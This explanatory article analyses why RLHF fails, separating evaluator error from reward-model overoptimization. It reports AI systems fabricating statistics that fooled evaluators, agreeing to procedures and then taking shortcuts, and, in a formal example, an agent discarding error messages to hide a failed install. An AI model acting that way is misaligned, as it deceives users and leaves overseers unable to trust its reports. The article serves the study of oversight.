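# Missing Information and Proxy Overoptimization: Telling Apart Two Causes of Specification Failure

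## From the intended goal to the training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mainly the language models behind chat assistants, toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the system toward outputs that the second model scores highly. A specification failure occurs when the system earns a high score but does badly by the standard its designers had in mind. One common explanation is that the people who judged the outputs lacked information they needed to tell whether an output was good. Another is that the score stopped tracking their judgments once training optimized heavily for it.

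Missing information and proxy overoptimization can both explain the same answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces such an answer from a model trained with RLHF. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long article on open-access journals. It chose the wrong one, that redirecting funds would leave publishers with more money, and supported it with what looked like quotations full of economic estimates for Britain, the United States and Australia, but it had made up the statistics. The human evaluator approved the answer and commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

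Evaluators in that study had three minutes and an article of several thousand words. The answer alone doesn't show whether they had too little time to check the figures or whether the score used in training had come to reward quoted figures even when they weren't real. If time was the problem, an evaluator with an hour would have rejected the answer, and the repair is more time or a search tool. If the model learned to exploit a flaw in the score, the repair is a better score or less training against it.

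### Why helpfulness is hard to specify

A rating reflects only what the evaluator could tell about a response at the time. Much of what makes an assistant helpful is hard to tell then, including whether its claims are true. Checking claims takes time or expertise, and when the text is fluent, it is hard to tell which sentences need checking.

Some of the work that matters to a user doesn't appear in the assistant's reply, so a rater who reads only the reply can't check it. For example, an auditor might tell an assistant to open fifty files one at a time. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave instructions of this kind to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and compared their replies with logs of what they did. Under default conditions, the models followed the procedure in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in ten out of ten sessions and took a shortcut in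 all ten. Nine raters who saw only the text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. The rates may not carry over to other set-ups, because this is one author's benchmark on models that newer ones have since replaced, and compliance rose to about 75% once Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible.

Other relevant facts do not exist yet when the rating is given. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but it had brought them no lasting gain in well-being over the control group. A rating at the end of the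 chat could not have included this result. Well-being is only one measure of help, though, and career advice can help in ways that a survey two weeks later misses.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real users' conversations with the assistant Claude that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, for example by scripting a whole personal message for the user to send. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted on such a script, often with regret ("it wasn't me"), but stayed above average when it showed that the user had come to believe something false. This is roughly what one would expect if ratings depend on what users know, since people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who hold a false belief do not. However, the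 data are observational and each rating covers a whole conversation, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern.

Paid evaluators are a step further from the intended goal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant whose training procedure became a standard. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labelers had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. They also stopped asking labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, because answering required "too much speculation" about how someone would later use the output.

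For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid all this by using a program to check the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistics, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue that such verifiable rewards complement human feedback but don't replace it, because they capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone. Developers now also train on synthetic data built from written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say human feedback still plays a central role.

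### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually begins with a model that already follows instructions passably because developers have trained it on demonstrations written by people. Developers sample several outputs from this starting model for the same prompt and ask evaluators which they prefer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. An AI model can also replace the human evaluators, at much lower cost and with biases of its own.

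The next step turns choices into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that each output has a hidden score and that evaluators choose the higher-scoring output more often, though not always. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability that an evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

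The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

Developers then fit a reward model. They typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that evaluators made. For each pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, they minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$.

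This expression depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward.

The noise in the choices also limits how well any reward model can predict them. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group about 70% of the time, which is close to how well a second labeler would do. But labelers can agree and still be wrong. If they all miss the same invented statistic, the data will contain a consistent preference for it, and the reward model will fit that preference like any other.

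### Optimization pressure and KL divergence

With the reward model in hand, developers train the assistant to earn high scores from it. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the model in small steps. The usual objective subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

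Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike the ones evaluators compared.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. One can estimate it by sampling outputs from the trained model, taking the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model favours outputs that the starting model seldom produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 6 nats means that the trained model's outputs are, on geometric average, about 400 times more probable under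 it than under the starting model.

Best-of-n selection applies pressure without any training. Draw n outputs from the starting model, score them all with the reward model, and keep the highest. The usual formula for its KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula can be derived from ranks. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output. Selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ among selected outputs is $-1/n$, so the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This derivation assumes that there are no ties, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the expression as a bound. For example, if the starting model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of a thousand copies changes nothing,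 and the true divergence is zero.

Pressure measured this way grows slowly with n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. KL divergence works well as a measure of pressure within a single method, but they warn against using it to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, and a model can drift in ways that increase the divergence without changing the reward.

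Best-of-n is also a quick way to find out what a reward model favours. Sharma and colleagues tried it with up to 32 samples, or about 2.5 nats, against a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used 360 synthetic prompts chosen to invite responses that could undermine a user's own judgment. Selection did not much change the share of such responses, so the reward model showed no strong preference for or against them, even though users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had favoured such conversations. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, but the result is a reason to distinguish user ratings from reward-model scores when discussing what training rewards.

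### Three rewards and two errors

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The target reward, $R^*$, is how good an output is by the standard the designers intend, with all relevant facts taken into account. In practice, researchers approximate it with experts who have no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The evaluator reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the rating an evaluator gives, based on what that person or AI model can see, understand and check. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, also called the proxy, is the score the system is optimized against, usually the output of a reward model.

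The gap between the training reward and the target then splits in two:

$$\underbrace{R^{\text{train}} - R^*}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{\big(R^{\text{human}} - R^*\big)}_{\text{evaluator error}} + \underbrace{\big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\big)}_{\text{proxy error}}.$$

With these signs, a positive error means that an output gets more credit than it should. Evaluator error can come from missing facts, bias (such as a liking for confident prose) or lack of skill. Proxy error covers only what goes wrong between the evaluators and the score. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, mentions models that repeat rare tokens (fragments of words) because a quirk of reward-model training gives them high scores. This is proxy error, since the repetition wouldn't fool any evaluator.

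Some invented numbers, on a scale where 0 is bad and 1 is good, show why the split is worth making.

| Output | $R^*$ | $R^{\text{human}}$ | $R^{\text{train}}$ | Evaluator error | Proxy error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with made-up statistics | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Repeated rare tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Flattery that evaluators like and the reward model scores low | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

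The made-up statistics and the rare tokens have the same total error. A perfectly fitted reward model would remove the error on the tokens but leave the statistics just as overrated. An evaluator with time to check the article would catch the statistics but wouldn't reduce the error on the tokens, which evaluators already reject. For flattery, the evaluators' error and the reward model's error cancel, so fitting the reward model more closely to the same evaluators would make the training reward a worse guide to the target.

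Real rewards do not share a scale. Correctness may be 0 or 1, a labeler may rate from 1 to 7, and a reward model outputs a number with no fixed limits. The reward model's zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average output to zero. The size of a unit isn't fixed either. Careless evaluators choose more randomly, which shrinks the fitted differences, so we cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a gap in quality was small and judged carefully or large and judged carelessly. Subtracting one raw reward from another therefore means little until they are normalized.

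Changes from the starting model are safer. Averaging each reward over the same prompts before and after training, and taking the difference, cancels every arbitrary constant, including those that vary by prompt. The units still have to match. One solution is to express each reward as a win rate against a fixed baseline, the form in which Ouyang and colleagues reported their human evaluations. In terms of changes (Δ), the split reads

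$$\Delta R^* = \Delta R^{\text{train}} - \Delta(\text{evaluator error}) - \Delta(\text{proxy error}),$$

so true quality falls whenever the two errors together grow faster than the training reward.

Missing information and overoptimization enter this picture at different points. Missing information is a fault in the source of the signal. The evaluator who approved the made-up statistics would have made the same mistake if nobody had ever trained on the rating. Overoptimization is a process, in which further pressure on the training reward brings less of the reward it stands for, and it can amplify any fault in the signal. The penalized objective above shows how. As Liu and colleagues explain, the model that maximizes it gives each output its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Writing the training reward as the target plus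 the two errors gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R^*}{\tau}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{evaluator error}}{\tau}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{proxy error}}{\tau}\right).$$

Errors by a hurried evaluator and errors in a badly fitted reward model affect an output's probability in the same way. One unit of undeserved credit from either source multiplies the output's probability, relative to that of an equally good output without it, by about 2.7 at τ = 1 and by about 148 at τ = 0.2, where the penalty is much weaker. If both errors were zero, more optimization pressure would produce better outputs. Wen and colleagues' example fits this account. Their model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the inventions more convincing afterwards.

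*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists both causes, under the names "Partially Observed Goals" and "Goodhart's Law", as separate sources of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's example of partial observation is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so may close its eyes. Its example of Goodhart's law is a robot that earns reward for using bleach, normally a sign of cleaning, and may pour the bleach down the drain. The first example also involves optimization. Any robot with a poor camera overlooks some dirt, but it gains from closing its eyes only if it is trained on a reward based on what the camera detects.

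Lambert describes overoptimization as a training run in which the true objective improves and then worsens while the proxy keeps rising. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which the same measure looks good on training data and poor on new data. Lambert takes user satisfaction as the true objective and the reward model's score as the proxy, so the gap between them includes both evaluator error and proxy error. He calls it an open question which errors in the process produce which failures. We can't answer it from the shape of the curve, because growth in either error would produce the same shape.

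## What happens when the evaluator cannot see the relevant facts

### How facts go missing

An evaluator may lack a fact because they couldn't see the system do its work. Shin's raters, for example, read the models' replies but not the logs. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ordinary ChatGPT users can have the same problem when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answers based on web pages that the model has read and they haven't.

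Other facts become known only after the rating, as with the career advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. *RLHS* (2025) describes the person giving feedback as having an uncertain belief about a world they can only partly see, and that belief is a forecast when the outcome is still in the future.

Evaluators can also have the evidence in front of them but find it too long or too technical to judge in the time allowed. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) distinguish access to what happened from the capacity to evaluate it. They recall a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved a grasp when the hand was only in front of the ball. More skill would hardly have helped, because the video did not show the gap between the hand and the ball. By contrast, a reader without mathematical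 training can see every line of an attempted proof of a conjecture but can't tell whether it is correct. Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators were closer to the reader of the proof.

Sometimes the evaluator knows a relevant fact that the learning algorithm doesn't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning any information that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. The paper gives the example of an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training then makes the assistant mention the grant less, which harms the students who depend on it.

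Suppose 80% of users value the other content one point more than the grant information, and 20% value the grant information ten points more. On average, users value the grant information 1.2 points more. Yet the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives it the higher score. This happens because each comparison counts equally, however strongly the user prefers one output. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank outputs by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

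The users in this example all judged their own interests correctly. The loss arises when the reward model merges their ratings, so it is proxy error rather than evaluator error. Including information about who was asking in the reward model's input might help, but giving the users more information would not. The same thing can happen when developers mix comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness and don't record which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "partial observability" for cases in which the learner has too little information, while Lang and colleagues use it for cases in which the evaluator does.

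A split vote doesn't show which kind of information is missing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider anonymous labels from people who have to pick a side. A 50–50 split could mean that two camps firmly disagree, that everyone is choosing at random, or that nobody has a preference and all would have abstained if they could. An evaluator who can't see enough to judge might have no preference, but a forced choice records one anyway. Asking the same people twice reveals the camps, because their members repeat their answers, and letting people abstain reveals the missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues prove this for an idealized model and have tested it only on synthetic data.

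### How little a hurried label reveals

An evaluator in a hurry may have all the evidence and notice little of it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with a small change to the Bradley–Terry formula. The logarithm of the odds that an evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \eta + \beta \Delta.$$

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the evaluator would find after full deliberation, and β ≥ 0 measures attention. The term η covers influences that don't depend on that difference, such as the order of the answers or a preference for a familiar format. The ordinary formula has η = 0 and β = 1.

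Suppose evaluators pick the better of two answers 55% of the time, and η is zero. The answers differ by 0.2 points if β = 1, but by 4 points if β = 0.05, enough for a fully attentive evaluator to choose correctly 98% of the time. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A reward model assigns a gap of 0.2 in both cases, so it scores a serious error that few evaluators notice the same as a trivial one.

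More labels help only slowly when β is small, because the information each label carries about Δ shrinks with the square of β. In the example, one fully attentive label identifies the better answer with more than 95% reliability. At β = 0.05, Xing's lower bound implies that no method can do so with fewer than about 80 labels, and at β = 0 no number is enough. If η is also unknown, the problem is worse, because any set of choice probabilities is consistent with any ranking of the answers for suitable values of η.

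Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority prefers the better output in every pair. Xing gives an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 88% because C's flaws are obvious next to B. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs ranks outputs by their average win rate, which is the Borda rule, so it ranks B (64%) above A (60%).

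The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive at best. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes between pairs of 32 language models on Chatbot Arena. If each model had a single score, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C would add up to the log-odds of A beating C. About 4.2% of the squared log-odds did not fit any such scoring, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it is not statistically significant when ties count as half a win. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce it.

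A second dataset, of 31,854 choices by 25 people, measures attention more directly. They chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and how strongly a given difference in angle affected their choices varied sixfold between people. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Response times gave somewhat more, falling from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, and Xing suggests that annotation platforms should record response times. However, trials in this task were difficult because the difference in angle was small, so the data can't show whether response times would reveal a large difference that evaluators overlook.

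In Xing's model, a lack of attention weakens a preference without reversing it, unless η pushes the other way. But Wen and colleagues' evaluator took the made-up statistics as proof that the answer was correct, rather than being undecided about them. To explain such mistakes, we need an account of what evaluators assume about the things they don't see.

### A model of partial observability

Lang and colleagues describe the system's work as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The world is in one of finitely many states. At each step the system chooses an action, and the state and action together set the probabilities of the next state. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, written π. One run produces a sequence of states $\vec{s} = s_0, \dots, s_T$, and each state has a true reward $R(s)$. The return $G$ adds up the rewards of a run, and $J$ is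 the average return of a policy:

$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim \pi}\big[G(\vec{s})\big].$$

The discount factor γ allows later rewards to count for less.

The system sees the states, but the evaluator sees only an observation of each one, $O(s_t)$, such as a line in a log. Different runs can produce the same observations $\vec{o}$. The evaluator therefore holds a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, which gives the probability of each run in light of the observations, and judges what they saw by its expected return:

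$$(BG)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

The evaluator chooses between two sets of observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected returns as the scores. The evaluator's belief can be badly wrong, since Lang and colleagues require only that its probabilities add up to one.

Standard RLHF ignores the difference between the run and the observations. It treats each choice as if the evaluator had seen the full sequence of states. With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm learns the exact probability of every choice. Inverting the sigmoid function turns each probability into a difference between two scores, and the differences fix all the scores up to a constant. But the scores behind the choices were the evaluator's expected returns, so what the algorithm recovers is

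$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (BG)\big(O(\vec{s})\big), \qquad \text{and training maximizes} \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big].$$

More data would bring the estimate closer to $G_{\text{obs}}$ but no closer to $G$. Two runs that look the same to the evaluator get the same score, however much they differ in value.

Here $G$ serves as the target reward and $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the evaluator reward, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ is evaluator error. Proxy error is zero because the learned score matches the evaluator's judgments exactly. The problem also affects direct preference optimization, as Lang and colleagues note, because that method trains a model without fitting a separate reward model but still uses the faulty comparisons.

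### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Evaluators can err in both directions, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each run:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big).$$

Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$. Two kinds of failure follow, both defined by comparison with a reference policy:

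- A policy π shows **deceptive inflation** relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Evaluators overestimate it more, and it looks better to them.
- A policy π shows **overjustification** relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Evaluators underestimate it less, but it is worse.

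Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification, the less familiar of the two, with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next, but instead goes through the work in detail for the full hour. The advisor is better informed, but the two of them have used the time badly.

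The main theorem (Theorem 4.5) assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. Let the policy $\pi^*$ maximize $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let the policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, as standard RLHF does, but not $J$. Then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

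The proof is short. For any run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must increase too, so overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. If overestimation rises, the result is deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ is also higher. If underestimation falls, the result is overjustification, because $J$ is also lower.

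The theorem describes what a failure will look like if one occurs. Partial observability doesn't always cause a failure, because sometimes the policy that looks best to the evaluator is the best. The theorem also compares changes in error rather than levels of error. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best policy looks better than it is, and others in which a poor policy looks worse than it is. The term "deceptive" doesn't imply intent, since it is defined only by average errors and average returns.

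### An agent that hides its errors

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the drivers. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that makes the command discard error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing about CUDA, and the true penalty is $5 + r$, where $r$ is the extra harm from hiding the failure.

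An evaluator who sees that the drivers are installed and finds no message about CUDA can't tell whether the agent stopped, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of $-4 - r$. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The expected return of the silent log is then $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. A visible failure has a return of −4. Successful installations look the same either way, so hiding errors pays whenever a silent log looks better than a visible failure:

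$$1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r) > -4 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

At $r = 1$, the threshold is about 83%, so evaluators who think it 80% likely that a silent log hides a failure would still train the agent to hide failures. Evaluators who consider hiding worse need less suspicion to prevent it. At $r = 20$, the threshold is 20%.

The following table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix to an installation that succeeds half the time, with $r = 1$.

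| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return $J$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ at $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ at $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The best policy is to log errors. At $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$, standard RLHF instead selects a policy that hides them, which looks 1.5 points better to the evaluators than it is. Logging has no overestimation error, so the hiding policy shows deceptive inflation. At $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$, the evaluators are suspicious enough that RLHF selects logging.

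Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. Trying openly has an average return of −2.5, and trying while hiding errors has −3.4. But an evaluator with $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ values the silent log of an agent that stopped at −4.4, so RLHF selects the open attempt. The agent gives up 3.5 points to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is overjustification. Below the 83% threshold, RLHF selects hiding instead. No value of $p_{\text{hide}}$ makes it select stopping, because when an agent hides its errors, a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful one leaves a much better log.

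The incentive also applies to events the agent didn't cause. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent that happens to start in a bad state skips a useful step because taking it would reveal the bad start.

Lang and colleagues also simulated the two-stage installation. They fitted a reward to the choices of an artificial evaluator and found that the agent's behavior switched exactly at the predicted threshold. The simulated world has seven states and no human evaluators, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that people form beliefs this way.

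### An agent that proves its work

In a companion example, a successful installation produces no output by default. The agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library, which earns 5 points if it succeeds and loses 1 point if it fails visibly. The agent can also produce a verbose log that proves success, with a penalty of $r$ because the evaluator prefers not to read it. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability $p_{\text{default}}$ that the agent installed it without any output, and otherwise that the agent never tried.

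With a 50% chance of success and $r = 1$, the quiet installation adds 2 points on average, the verbose one adds 1.5, and stopping adds nothing. A skeptical evaluator with $p_{\text{default}} = 0.1$ values the quiet installation at −0.25 and the verbose one at 1.5, so RLHF selects the verbose installation, which is overjustification. A trusting evaluator with $p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$ gives an agent that stops 4.5 points for work it never did, so RLHF selects stopping. RLHF switches between these two choices at $p_{\text{default}} = 0.3$. It never selects the quiet installation, because stopping produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

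With the trusting evaluator, stopping counts as deceptive inflation, as one would expect. Oddly, it also counts as overjustification. An agent that does no work leaves the evaluator no work to underestimate, so $\bar{E}^-$ falls to zero even though the agent has explained nothing. The formal definition of overjustification is therefore wider than the example of the student suggests.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

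These failures arise partly because standard RLHF uses the wrong model of the evaluator. Developers could try modeling the evaluator's beliefs during training, but Lang and colleagues show that even an exact model of those beliefs and unlimited comparisons may not be enough to determine the return.

The evaluator's choices depend on $G$ only through the expected returns $BG$. Suppose a function $G'$ has an expected value of zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. Then $G$ and $G + G'$ lead to exactly the same choices. All such functions together form the kernel of $B$, written $\ker B$. A return must also be a sum of rewards for individual states. If Γ is the map from rewards to returns, the functions that meet this condition form its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde{G}$ is compatible with the evaluator's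 choices if and only if

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

for some constant $c$. They call $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. Both kinds of success are worth 10 points, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, the comparisons determine only that their average is 10. Values of 0 for success with logging and 20 for success without it would fit just as well, and an agent trained on them would hide errors. With a 50% chance of success and $r = 1$, moving slightly more than half a point from success with logging to success without it is enough to make hiding errors the higher-scoring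 policy. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of this case, training with the correct belief model still produced an agent that hid its errors.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator can't distinguish a quiet success from no attempt, because returns are sums over states and the missing value can be calculated from other runs with unmistakable logs. The return from installing Python and stopping equals the return from doing nothing, plus the return from installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, minus the return from failing to install NumPy at the start. Developers who know how the evaluator interprets a silent log can then work out the value of the quiet success. When there is no ambiguity, a small mistake in what developers assume the evaluator believes also causes only a small error in the return they infer.

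Where ambiguity remains, modeling the evaluator correctly can make things worse. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three actions. Two look alike and have the same value, and the third is better. Standard RLHF selects the third. A learner that correctly models the evaluator's beliefs could settle on a reward function that fits the evaluator's comparisons but ranks one of the lookalikes highest. More comparisons of the same kind can't rule this out. Developers need further assumptions about the reward or new information, perhaps from the system itself. Research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to get such information from the system.

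### When the evaluator knows the policy

Partial observability does no harm on average in one case. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for the agent's policy if the evaluator knows exactly what that policy is, understands how the environment works, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

The CUDA example shows why. An evaluator who knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors will treat every silent log as a failure. Their $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 1, and they value the policy at 3 points on average. An evaluator who knows that the agent always stops has a $p_{\text{hide}}$ of 0 and values that policy at 1 point. Both values are correct. An evaluator who knows the agent's policy may misjudge single runs, but the mistakes cancel across all runs. They could even rate the policy without looking at any logs.

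Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it wouldn't fix standard RLHF, which gives each run one score whatever policy produced it. No single $p_{\text{hide}}$ is right for both an agent that hides its failures and one that always stops. But the exception shows that the harm depends both on how little the evaluator sees and on whether their beliefs fit the policy they are judging, which changes during training.

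### How far the assumptions reach

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to expected returns, an assumption known as Boltzmann rationality. Thresholds such as $5/(5 + r)$ depend on this assumption, but real people don't behave this way. If people's attention varies between comparisons, as Xing describes, their choices may not fit any single set of scores.

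But this problem does not depend on Boltzmann rationality. Suppose an agent can make a thorough repair or a sloppy one, and an attempt at the thorough one occasionally ends in a visible failure. The two repairs look the same, so any score learned from the evaluator's choices must be equal for both. If that score is higher than the score for a visible failure, the sloppy repair is the safer way to earn it. If it is lower, the agent does best by failing. Lang and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that standard RLHF would not prefer the thorough repair, however the evaluator chose between the observations.

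The assumption of finitely many states matters more for the evaluator's beliefs than for the theorem. The identity in the proof is a subtraction, and it holds wherever the averages exist. But the evaluator must assign a probability to every possible sequence of states, and nobody can do that for a codebase or a week of an agent's work. Lang and Forré replace these beliefs with judgments about a limited set of features, such as whether a proof is correct. If an evaluator values a correct proof at 10 points and believes to a degree of 0.9 that a worthless proof is correct, they will give it 9 points even though they can read every line. This version covers evaluators who lack expertise as well as those who lack access. It is purely theoretical, and developers would still have to find out which features an evaluator has in mind.

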